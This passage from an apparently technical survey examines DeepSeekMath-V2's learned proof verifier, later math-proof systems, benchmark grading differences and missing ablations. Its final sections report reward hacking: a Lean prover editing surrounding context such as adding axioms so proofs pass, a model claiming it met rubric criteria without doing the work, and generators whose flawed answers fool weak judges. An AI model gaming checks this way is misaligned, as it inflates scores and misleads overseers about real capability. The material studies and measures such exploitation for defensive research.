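| *IMO-ProofBench* Advanced | High-compute search | 61.9% | Experts |

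The 91 in-house problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics and inequalities, and are about as hard as those in China's national high-school league. Each model wrote eight proofs per problem, and DeepSeek's final verifier graded each proof as correct or incorrect by majority vote over eight analyses.

This method may favour DeepSeek's model, which was trained to satisfy a verifier of this kind. Suppose DeepSeek's model and a rival each write sound proofs 60% of the time. The verifier accepts all of these, but also accepts 20% of the rival's flawed proofs and 40% of those from DeepSeek's model, which has learned to avoid the errors that the verifier catches. The rival would then score 68% and DeepSeek's model 76%, although their proofs are equally good. Experts could have estimated this bias by marking a sample of proofs from each model, but the paper reports no such check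 for these problems.

Automatic grading can be too generous even when averaged over many runs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, another DeepSeek model, to grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on the Advanced set 64 times. The average score was 73.8%, almost 12 points above the experts' score. A stricter way of combining the 64 grades gave 57.7%, about 4 points below the experts' score. The final verifier may be more or less lenient than this grader.

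### Results graded by experts

The contest results are stronger evidence, because the experts who marked them did not contribute to the generator's reward. For each problem, they assessed the proof that had scored highest in the search. If the unsolved CMO problem earned no marks, the overall score of 73.8% implies that the partly solved one earned about 43% of its marks. On the Putnam, where the best human participant scored 90, the model solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made only minor errors on the other.

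The expert marks also support the stopping rule, because the verifier's confidence generally matched the experts' judgment on these 24 contest problems. The problems that the model fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and for the others, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. The paper doesn't report how many flawed proofs, if any, passed every check.

The comparison with other systems on *IMO-ProofBench* is less exact because DeepSeek's own experts marked its proofs, using the benchmark's guidelines, while the other scores came from the benchmark's creators. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* gives the figures from DeepSeek's chart. On the Advanced set, Gemini Deep Think, the Google system that reached gold-medal level at IMO 2025, led with 65.7%, compared with 61.9% for DeepSeekMath-V2. The other models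 scored between 3.8% and 37.6%. On the Basic set, no other system scored above 89.0%. If each problem is worth 7 points, as at the IMO, Deep Think's lead on the Advanced set is 8 points out of 210, which slightly stricter or more lenient graders could change. Grading differences would not as easily explain DeepSeekMath-V2's much larger lead over most other models.

Some of the test problems may also have been in the training data. Problems and solutions from CMO 2024 and Putnam 2024 had been public for about a year when DeepSeek published its results, and the IMO 2025 problems for about four months. DeepSeek took its training problems from contests, and the paper doesn't describe a check for overlap with the tests.

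### What the missing ablations leave open

The paper contains no ablation that isolates the effect of meta-verification, self-analysis or automatic labelling on the final proofs. An ablation removes one part of a system to measure its effect.

The shortlist results show that the trained generator can rank its own proofs by the verifier's standard, but this ability may come from its earlier training as a verifier rather than from self-analysis training. The effect of automatic labelling is just as hard to assess, because the last two iterations, which used automatic labels, also gave the models more training and exposed the verifier to newer proofs. The paper doesn't include scores for each iteration, which would show whether the models kept improving after the human labels ended.

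We also can't tell how much of the contest performance came from training and how much from the search. Every expert-graded result used both a trained model and a very large amount of computation, and the paper doesn't report the same search run with the model that training started from.

Other systems show that a good search can achieve a lot without special training. Huang and Yang's verification-and-refinement pipeline also reached gold-medal level on the IMO 2025 problems using existing models, though six problems are too few to compare the approaches well. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a search with off-the-shelf models whose best run on the 30 problems of the Advanced set scored higher than DeepSeekMath-V2 when experts graded it. The search also scored more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's pipeline when both used the same underlying model, at about a tenth of the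 cost, so search design alone can make a large difference.

That work used some models newer than the one DeepSeek started from, so its result doesn't show that DeepSeek's training was unnecessary. To measure what the training added, researchers would have to give DeepSeek's starting model the same search budget as the trained model and have the same experts mark both sets of proofs without knowing which model wrote them.

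## Later systems that kept or dropped parts of the design

DeepSeek's paper doesn't show which parts of its design a strong proof generator needs. Later systems each kept some parts and dropped others, which gives some clues. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a model from Nvidia, and *QED-Nano* describes a much smaller one from Carnegie Mellon University, Hugging Face, ETH Zurich and Project Numina. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents SU-01, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and four universities. Moshkov and colleagues built the Nemotron system that competed at IMO 2026.

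| System | Parameters | Judge during proof training | Judge retrained | Meta-verifier | Self-analysis rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) | 685 billion | Its own verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (March 2026) | 30 billion | None, imitation only | – | No | No |
| QED-Nano (April 2026) | 4 billion | gpt-oss-20b with marking schemes | No | No | No |
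| SU-01 (May 2026) | 30 billion | DeepSeekMath-V2 | No | No | No |
| Nemotron for IMO 2026 (September 2026) | 550 billion | A separate model | Not described | Only as examples to imitate | No |

None of the later papers describes retraining a judge as the generator improved, and none of the systems rewarded the generator for its self-analysis. But all four systems learned from models that DeepSeek trained. QED-Nano imitated proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, and one part of the IMO 2026 system imitated DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nemotron-Cascade 2 and SU-01 imitated DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model whose own training, according to Li and colleagues, included proof rewards in the style of DeepSeekMath-V2. A system that dropped the meta-verifier may therefore have benefited from one indirectly.

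### Imitation without a reward for proofs

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 dropped more of the design than the other systems did. It was trained to imitate about 410,000 proofs and 400,000 proof analyses that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale generated for 98,000 problems. Its later reinforcement learning covered instruction following, tool use, programming and other tasks, but had no stage for proofs. At test time, it used DeepSeek's search method.

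With the search, the smaller model scored 72.9% on *IMO-ProofBench*, compared with 78.6% for DeepSeekMath-V2's published proofs under the same grader. On the Advanced half, its score rose from 40.7% after the first round of the search to 53.4% after the fifth, compared with 57.7% for DeepSeekMath-V2. A model with a good teacher and a good search can therefore approach DeepSeekMath-V2's score without any proof reward of its own.

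The size of the remaining gap is uncertain for two reasons. The grader, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, had also written the smaller model's training examples, so it might miss errors the smaller model had learned from it. But the Nvidia researchers ran a smaller search on 41 of the 60 problems to save computation, which probably lowered the smaller model's score.

The model also scored 35 of 42 points on the IMO 2025 problems, the minimum for a gold medal. One of the paper's authors, a 2015 gold medallist, marked the solutions except the one to Problem 2, a geometry problem. That solution used so much coordinate algebra that the researchers thought a person would struggle to check every step. They instead gave it to a model with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the model awarded it 7 points.

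There is some reason to doubt a model's mark on such a proof. An experienced evaluator on the *QED-Nano* team reviewed a sample of their system's proofs and disagreed most with the automatic grader over a computation-heavy solution to Problem 2, which had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Long calculations can still succeed on this problem, since three experts gave full marks to SU-01's coordinate proof. But without its 7 points on Problem 2, Nemotron-Cascade 2 would have had a silver-medal score.

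### QED-Nano: a small judge with a marking scheme

QED-Nano started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model. In the first stage, it learned to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. The team collected 7,500 proofs of 4,300 problems, but training on one correct proof per problem worked better than training on all 7,500.

In the second stage, gpt-oss-20b scored the model's proofs from 0 to 7. To make the task easier for this fairly small judge, Gemini 3 Pro first wrote a marking scheme for each problem, including claims that earn no points and mistakes that cap the score.

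The team chose the judge by testing how well candidates compared proofs of the same problem. They subtracted the problem's average mark from each proof's mark, then measured how far the result differed from a reference grader's. On one test set, with Gemini 3 Pro as the reference, the average difference was 1.19 points for gpt-oss-20b and 1.16 for the six times larger gpt-oss-120b. The prompt mattered more than model size. On a second set, with human marks for 438 solutions, a strict prompt reduced gpt-oss-20b's average difference from 1.56 points to 1.21.

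The table shows results for each stage and for two other models. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs on the two proof benchmarks, while *IMO-AnswerBench* checks only final answers.

| Model | *IMO-ProofBench* | ProofBench | *IMO-AnswerBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
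| With extra inference | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (the judge) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |

On *IMO-ProofBench*, imitation accounts for almost all the improvement before extra inference. Reinforcement learning added half a point, well within the variation between runs. On ProofBench, it added 11.6 points. Part of that gain could come from fitting the marking style, because the judge's prompt and the marking schemes follow the method of Ma and colleagues, who created ProofBench. But accuracy on final answers also rose by 10 points, which marking style can't explain.

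Imitating long proofs from a much stronger model left QED-Nano prone to repeating itself until it reached the length limit. About 60% of its attempts hit this limit early in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also fixed this problem. The attempts became shorter as training continued, so part of the improvement may come from finishing more proofs.

After training, QED-Nano scored higher than its own judge on all three benchmarks. So a judge doesn't have to be better at writing proofs than the generator, at least if it has a marking scheme to grade against. A spot check found no clear evidence that QED-Nano had exploited the Gemini grader.

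### Different searches with the same model

The QED-Nano team also tested how much the search contributes, using the trained model with several methods on *IMO-ProofBench*:

| Method | Score | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 40.0% | 94,000 |
| Reasoning cache | 44.0% | 237,000 |
| DeepSeek's search | 54.0% | 1,606,000 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 56.9% | 2,046,000 |

With a reasoning cache, the model repeatedly summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The model also does this during training. In recursive self-aggregation, the model writes many solutions, then writes new ones after reading random selections of the old ones. This method doesn't score individual proofs. A model judge compares the remaining solutions only at the end, in a knockout tournament.

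DeepSeek's search and self-aggregation both helped far more than the cache. Their scores differed by 2.9 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs, and self-aggregation used 27% more tokens. For this model, writing out an analysis of every proof had no clear advantage over reading several attempts and combining them. The result might differ for a model that is better at finding faults, such as DeepSeekMath-V2.

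DeepSeek's search lowered QED-Nano's accuracy on *IMO-AnswerBench*, where only the final answer counts, from 66.3% to 58.3%. According to the team, the method rejects correct answers that skip some details and replaces them with answers that look more rigorous but are sometimes wrong. It raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy there from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model.

### SU-01: DeepSeekMath-V2 as a frozen judge

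SU-01 reused DeepSeek's trained model directly. Li and colleagues started with P1-30B-A3B, a model that was already good at physics and mathematics problems, and trained it in three stages:

1. **Imitation:** the model learned from 338,000 examples by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, including examples of checking and repairing solutions.
2. **Rewards for final answers:** the model trained for 96 steps on 8,967 problems with checkable answers.
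3. **Rewards for proofs:** it trained for another 104 steps on these problems and 16,287 others, many of which ask for a proof. DeepSeekMath-V2 read each mathematical solution, after a filter had replaced malformed text, and gave it a 1 or a 0.

One of the third stage's two additions reused failed attempts. When fewer than half of the attempts at a problem passed, some of the failed ones became new exercises in which SU-01 had to criticise its old solution and write a better one. These exercises made up 20% of the training problems. SU-01 earned a reward only if the repaired proof passed, whereas the generator in DeepSeek's design can also earn some reward for admitting a fault that it can't repair.

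The other addition was experience replay. If exactly one of eight attempts at a problem passed, the researchers stored that proof and added it to later groups of attempts at the same problem, until the model could solve it about half the time. Without replay, if each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, only 34% of groups of eight contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Adding a stored success lets the model learn from its failures in every group.

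Replay also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the model writes a correct proof 2% of the time, and the judge accepts all correct proofs and 5% of flawed ones. About 71% of the accepted proofs would be flawed, and replay would train the model on them repeatedly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes errors but consider a stored proof safer than a solution that merely ends in the right answer. They don't report how many of the stored proofs were sound.

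The table shows how the model's scores changed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader for *IMO-ProofBench*:

| Stage | *IMO-AnswerBench* | *IMO-ProofBench* Basic | *IMO-ProofBench* Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Rewards for final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Rewards for proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| Extra inference | – | 91.0% | 49.5% |

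Rewarding the model only for its final answers, not its reasoning, still improved its proofs considerably. It had already learned to write careful arguments by imitation, so when it solved more problems, it also proved more of them. Rewarding proofs then raised the Advanced score by 12.9 points and left the other two scores nearly unchanged.

This is the closest any of the four systems comes to measuring what a learned proof verifier contributes as a reward. A different model did the grading, so the gain isn't just from learning to score well with DeepSeekMath-V2. But the third stage also added repair exercises, replay and new problems, and it more than doubled the number of reinforcement learning steps. Li and colleagues don't report a run that continued with final-answer rewards for those 104 steps, or one that used the proof rewards without the repair exercises and replay.

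SU-01 scored 57.6% overall on *IMO-ProofBench* with single attempts and 70.2% with extra inference using Huang and Yang's verification-and-refinement loop, which accepts a proof once it passes five checks in a row. The loop also raised SU-01's score on the IMO 2025 problems from 21 to 35 points, and on the 2026 US olympiad from 15 to 35, equal to the best of 340 human competitors. Three gold medallists marked the proofs from the loop, and the lowest of their marks counted. An automatic grader marked the single attempts, so part of the difference could come from the change of grader.

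SU-01 and QED-Nano both trained successfully with a frozen judge, but in easier conditions than DeepSeek's. SU-01's judge was over twenty times larger than the generator, and QED-Nano's had marking schemes. DeepSeek's generator starts as a copy of its verifier and can catch up with it more easily. SU-01 also trained against its judge for only 104 steps, perhaps too few for the generator to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses. These results show that a frozen judge can be enough to bring a small model closer to an existing large one. They are much weaker evidence that a frozen judge can improve the largest model, for which no stronger judge exists.

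### Training two Nemotron specialists

The IMO 2026 system was closer to DeepSeek's in size. Moshkov and colleagues trained two specialised versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra and used them together with the original.

One version learned by imitation from 414,890 examples. Of these, 236,360 were proof analyses and 52,016 were examples of meta-verification. The rest showed how to write or revise proofs. The researchers don't compare this version with one trained without the meta-verification examples, so the effect of those examples is unknown.

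The other version learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning. Its reward used DeepSeek's formula but gave the proof score full weight (α = 1) and the self-analysis none (β = 0), which also removed the meta-verifier from the generator's reward. Moshkov and colleagues don't explain the change, but their choice of training problems may have made the self-analysis term less useful, since it matters most when every attempt at a problem fails. They used 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Even if the model solved a problem only a quarter of the time, all 16 attempts in a training group would fail just 1% of the time.

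The researchers then ran a full search with each version on 30 development problems, and a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the final proofs out of 210 points:

| Version | Problems with an accepted proof after round 1 | After round 8 | Jury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 23 | 162 |
| Imitation | 10 | 21 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 23 | 180 |
| All three together | 13 | 25 | 188 |

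The version trained by reinforcement learning improved on the original by 18 points without a reward for self-analysis. Training can therefore work without that reward, but it is unknown whether the reward would help, because no version was trained with it.

Combining versions worked better than running one for longer. With 128 first-round attempts per problem from the reinforcement-learning version, the best proofs scored 135 points. Doubling the attempts raised this to 139. Using the same number of extra tokens for 64 attempts from the imitation version instead raised it to 159, because the two versions solved different problems. DeepSeek's search used a single model for everything, so it couldn't benefit from such differences.

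### How strict a panel of verifiers should be

During the search, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 separate judgments, eight from each of the two specialised versions, gave it a score of 1. Moshkov and colleagues compared this rule with alternatives on 300 proofs from the development problems, counting a proof as sound if the jury gave it 7 points. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

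| Verifiers and rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 67% |
| Imitation, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 83% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 92% |
| Both specialists, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 63% |
| Both specialists, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 65% |

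The set contains unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these percentages are useful for comparing rules but don't describe the search as a whole.

The two specialists accepted similar shares of the sound proofs, but the imitation version accepted only about a third as many flawed ones. It had trained on hundreds of thousands of proof analyses, while the other version had trained only to write proofs. This supports training a verifier specifically to check proofs, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

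The strict rule rejects four out of five sound proofs, but this does little harm in a search because a rejected proof usually stays among the candidates. The model can revise it, or submit it later if it finds nothing better. A false acceptance, however, can end the search with a wrong proof. Relaxing the rule to 14 of 16 would have admitted about 27 more sound proofs and 28 more flawed ones.

When used alone, the imitation version accepted eight flawed proofs. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of these, while the original model, with the same number of judgments, rejected two. Two versions of one model can therefore catch some of each other's mistakes.

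But both specialists accepted two proofs that the jury marked down. One lost a point for a minor formality. The other, the proof with the wrong optimum that all three versions had passed, relied on the false assumption that the columns of a grid could be rearranged without affecting the problem. SU-01 made the same type of error in its failed solution to Problem 6 of IMO 2025, so models from different developers may tend to make this mistake.

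Other experiments tested how much checking the search needs. In one, the researchers gave each first-round proof three judgments instead of 64 and kept the best 32 proofs for revision. For 44% of the problems that the normal search had solved in later rounds, this discarded the proof from which the successful one had developed. Human experts checked 14 of the successful proofs and found 13 fully correct. The researchers also tried ranking proofs by how few scores of 0 they had received instead of by their average score, since the lowest score had often reflected a real gap. This produced more accepted proofs in the first round of revision, but both methods eventually solved 44 of 51 problems.

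### Two overrated proofs at IMO 2026

At the contest, the system wrote 384 first attempts at each problem, using all three versions and eight different prompts. If it hadn't accepted a proof, it revised up to 16 of the best candidates in each later round. The versions then gave the finalists 48 marks from 0 to 7, and the system submitted the one with the highest average. Official IMO graders marked the six submissions:

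| Problem | Accepted by all 16 judgments | Official mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7 |
| 2 | Yes | 7 |
| 3 | No | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | 7 |
| 6 | No | 1 |

The total of 30 points was one point above the gold-medal threshold. Every proof that passed the unanimous rule received full marks. No proof passed for Problems 3 and 6, so the system kept searching until the time limit of four and a half hours and then submitted its best unaccepted proofs, both found in the first 100 minutes.

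The system also estimated its score during the contest by taking the highest average verifier score for each problem, converting it to a 7-point scale and adding up the results. The final estimate was roughly 32 points. After the contest, the jury from the development tests marked the same proofs and also gave them about 32. Both estimates were about two points too high, even though they had agreed closely throughout the search. Moshkov and colleagues traced the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6 and attribute it to a blind spot that model judges share.

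The four accepted proofs account for 28 points, which leaves about 4 points in each estimate for the other two problems, compared with 2 from the official graders. The verifiers and the jury gave too much credit for partial progress on these two problems, but neither considered the proofs close to complete.

Another possible explanation is that the jury had no official marking scheme, and an IMO scheme may give few points for steps that look substantial but don't lead to the main idea. The verifiers' scale is also a problem because a score of 0.5 for a proof with minor errors converts to 3.5 points. Both estimates could therefore be too high even if the models had found every gap. Comparing the faults the models reported with those the official graders found would help separate the two explanations, but Moshkov and colleagues don't publish such a comparison.

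Either way, the error was twice the margin by which the system reached gold, so an estimate like this can't settle whether a system deserves a medal.

The verifiers still ranked some unfinished proofs usefully. The researchers let the system continue after the contest, and it found a new proof for Problem 6 after almost eight and a half hours in total. The panel didn't accept this proof either, but rated it higher than the submitted one. Independent mathematicians, also working without the official marking scheme, gave it 4 points out of 7.

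### Why system comparisons can't replace ablations

It is tempting to put the scores of all these systems in one list and ask which design works best. But even for a single system, the result depends heavily on the search and the grader:

| System | Search | Grader | *IMO-ProofBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek's search | Human experts | 80.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek's search | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.6% |
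| DeepSeekMath-V2 | None | Gemini 3 Pro | 57.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | DeepSeek's search | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 72.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% |
| SU-01 | Huang and Yang's loop | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% |
| SU-01 | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6% |
| QED-Nano | Self-aggregation | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.9% |
| QED-Nano | None | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0% |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 is ahead of SU-01 in one comparison and behind it in another. SU-01 appears to match DeepSeekMath-V2, which is also its judge, when neither uses search, but the two scores come from different graders.

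Testing the systems under the same conditions would solve only part of the problem of comparing them. Li and colleagues tested several models with the same grader and without search, and SU-01 scored 57.6%, compared with 56.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But SU-01 had learned from that model's solutions and then from DeepSeekMath-V2's verdicts, and both of these strong teachers were over twenty times its size. Its score therefore isn't evidence that a simpler method would have produced those teachers.

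The same applies to the parts that later systems dropped. If QED-Nano does well without a meta-verifier, meta-verification may add little, or it may have improved the DeepSeekMath-V2 proofs that QED-Nano copied. An ablation would distinguish between these possibilities by training DeepSeekMath-V2 with and without the meta-verifier, keeping the starting model, data, search and graders the same.

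## How generators exploit proof verifiers, and the countermeasures

A generator exploits its verifier when training raises the verifier's scores without a matching rise in the number of correct proofs. To show this, researchers have to track both the verifier's scores and judgments of correctness from a source that played no part in the reward, at the start of training and again later. The table shows three possible results of the same training run, with 100 proofs in each row and a verifier that accepts every sound proof.

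| | Sound proofs | Flawed proofs accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 20 | 8 of 80 | 28 | 29% |
| Better proofs | 60 | 4 of 40 | 64 | 6% |
| Some of both | 40 | 24 of 60 | 64 | 38% |
| Exploitation only | 20 | 44 of 80 | 64 | 69% |

The average score rises from 0.28 to 0.64 in all three cases. The eight flawed proofs accepted at the start are errors the verifier makes before the generator has learned anything from it. Exploitation is the later rise in the share of flawed proofs accepted, from 10% to 40% or 55%. The verifier hasn't changed, unlike in the "always-yes collapse" of a shared model, but the generator now produces more of the flaws that the verifier misses. GRPO reinforces whatever earned a high score, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

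Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the record of a training run can't by itself reveal whether the verifier accepted wrong responses. Two worlds can have the same verifier and the same scores, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The training updates are then also the same, so a program that monitors only the training run can't tell the two worlds apart. Their result assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. A learned proof verifier can give different verdicts on the same proof, so running it repeatedly provides some extra information, but not about a flaw that it misses every time.

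Moya and colleagues also work out when correctness falls while the reward rises. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) of all responses are correct. Over a short stretch of training in which p rises, correctness falls if:

p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

For example, if p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and q from 0.20 to 0.40, the share of correct responses falls from 0.40 to 0.36. The decline can compound, because when errors make up more of the accepted responses, they also get more weight in the next update.

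The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper reports no measured exploitation of its verifier by its generator, but it also reports no test that would have detected any, so exploitation may still have occurred. Experts' marks on contest problems show that the finished system could write correct proofs, but those proofs came from a very large search. A test for exploitation would instead need random samples of the proofs the verifier accepted at several points in training.

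### Cases in and near proof training

SU-01 was trained on proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2 as a frozen judge. Li and colleagues expected this reward to be easier to exploit than a check of the final answer, so a program screened each response before the judge read it. The program looked for leaked formatting markers like those that separate chat turns, unbalanced markers around the model's private reasoning, and severe repetition. It replaced any response that had one of these problems with a safe stock answer. A stray marker could, for instance, lead the judge to read part of the proof as an instruction.

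Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether SU-01 ever earned a reward with malformed text, so the filter was a precaution, not evidence of exploitation. The gains under a different grader don't rule out some exploitation.

The *QED-Nano* team spot-checked 14 problems, including all six from IMO 2025, and found no clear sign of exploitation. The automatic grader was sometimes slightly too generous, but it disagreed widely with the team's evaluator only on Problem 2, where it gave 7 points to a computation-heavy proof that the evaluator gave 0. The model had written that proof using DeepSeek's search. It used the letter D for a point, then for the constant γ² + Δ², and later treated D² as equal to the same constant. It also got another formula wrong and skipped long calculations that it described as straightforward.

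The team doesn't regard this as deliberate exploitation, because other models often tried similar calculations on the problem. The team didn't measure whether such proofs became more common, or passed more often, during training, and whether this was exploitation at all depends on that. The check also examined grading by Gemini 3 Pro, which judged the finished model, rather than by gpt-oss-20b, which supplied the reward. A trick that worked only on gpt-oss-20b could therefore have gone unnoticed.

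Another proof in the same review contains an error that a proof verifier might easily miss. The argument needed the inverse hyperbolic tangent to be convex (to curve upwards) everywhere between −1 and 1, but it is convex only for positive numbers. Convexity depends on the sign of the second derivative. The model computed the first derivative, 1/(1 − x²), which is positive on the whole interval, and presented it as the second. The evaluator gave the proof 0 points and noted that the verifier had apparently missed the switch, but one such proof doesn't show a trend.

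A cruder trick is to make claims without content, which a model trained on science questions learned to do. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for meeting a list of criteria for each question, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In one version, the model first imitated answers by a larger model that had seen the criteria and had been told to maximise its score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this version's answers for mentioning the criteria or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

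One task was to derive a probability distribution for a physical system whose particles must keep a minimum distance apart. The model's answer contained claims that it derived the distribution, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks for claiming to provide the derivation. An answer with explicit formulas, from a version of the model with different initial training, scored 0.648.

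Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The exploiting version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other version, which had learned from the larger model's token probabilities instead of its finished answers, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suspect that the first version picked up the claims by imitation and that the reward then amplified them. In another run, where the larger model had no instruction to maximise its score, reinforcement learning led to outlines that earned credit without the required content.

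A proof generator could do something similar by claiming that it has checked every case. DeepSeek's verifier doesn't see the generator's self-analysis, so it can't be influenced by such claims there, but the generator could still put them in the proof.

Formal checking doesn't rule out exploitation either. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Meituan that writes proofs in Lean. Around step 80 of training, its pass rate surged. The checking program compiled each proof and confirmed that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. The model could therefore change the context in which Lean checked the theorem, for instance by adding its own axiom. The team wrote a stricter check, returned to step 80 and resumed training. The table shows the results for 1,024 proofs from each version.

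| Check | Exploiting model, step 100 | Retrained model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Surrounding text is also legitimate | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The model that exploited the loophole looked much better under the old checks but wrote far fewer valid proofs. Even after the repair, 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old checks failed the new one. The team could still identify the loophole exactly and close it with a program, but no program can test whether a step in ordinary mathematical prose is justified.

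### Weak and strong judges compared

Controlled studies can measure exploitation directly because the researchers choose the judge and keep an independent measure of quality. None of the three main studies uses proofs.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. As in the study with the missing derivation, a judge decided which criteria each answer met. The researchers ran the same training with a weak judge and a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers separately, and its judgments didn't affect the reward.

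Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now considered met but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. Their exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members consider unmet. If the judge newly considers 100 equally important criteria met and all three panel members consider 39 of them unmet, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Subject | Initial agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate during training |
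|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's assessment levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate.

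The flat rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a better judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But a judge that makes occasional random errors would also give some wrong new credits at every checkpoint, even if the generator had learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses.

The researchers sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by the judge's mistake. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent in a proof.

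| The judge's mistake | Share | Equivalent in a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Accepting one direction of an "if and only if" |
| Treats something unstated as if it were there | 34.6% | Filling in a missing justification |
| Accepts something related but not the same | 29.4% | Accepting a lemma that is weaker than the one needed |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also changed little during training, so the generator seems to have caused more of the same errors instead of discovering new kinds. If this holds for proofs, verifier developers could learn a lot from the errors a verifier makes before training starts.

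### Exploits that look like ordinary mistakes

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied a task closer to proof checking. Two Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. A frozen judge was given each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the final answer was right. Wang tested 12 pairs of generator and judge. The table shows five of these pairs and a control that rewarded correct answers directly, each run for 150 steps.

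| Generator | Source of the reward | Accuracy on new problems | Share of these answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
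| 1.5 billion | Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any checkpoint in any of the 12 pairs. On a larger set of 500 problems, rewarding correct answers raised the bigger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the method could improve this model's accuracy when the reward was right. The smaller generator made no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its flat accuracy can't be blamed on the judges.

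The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The generator calculated each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. A filter for strange formatting would not catch this answer.

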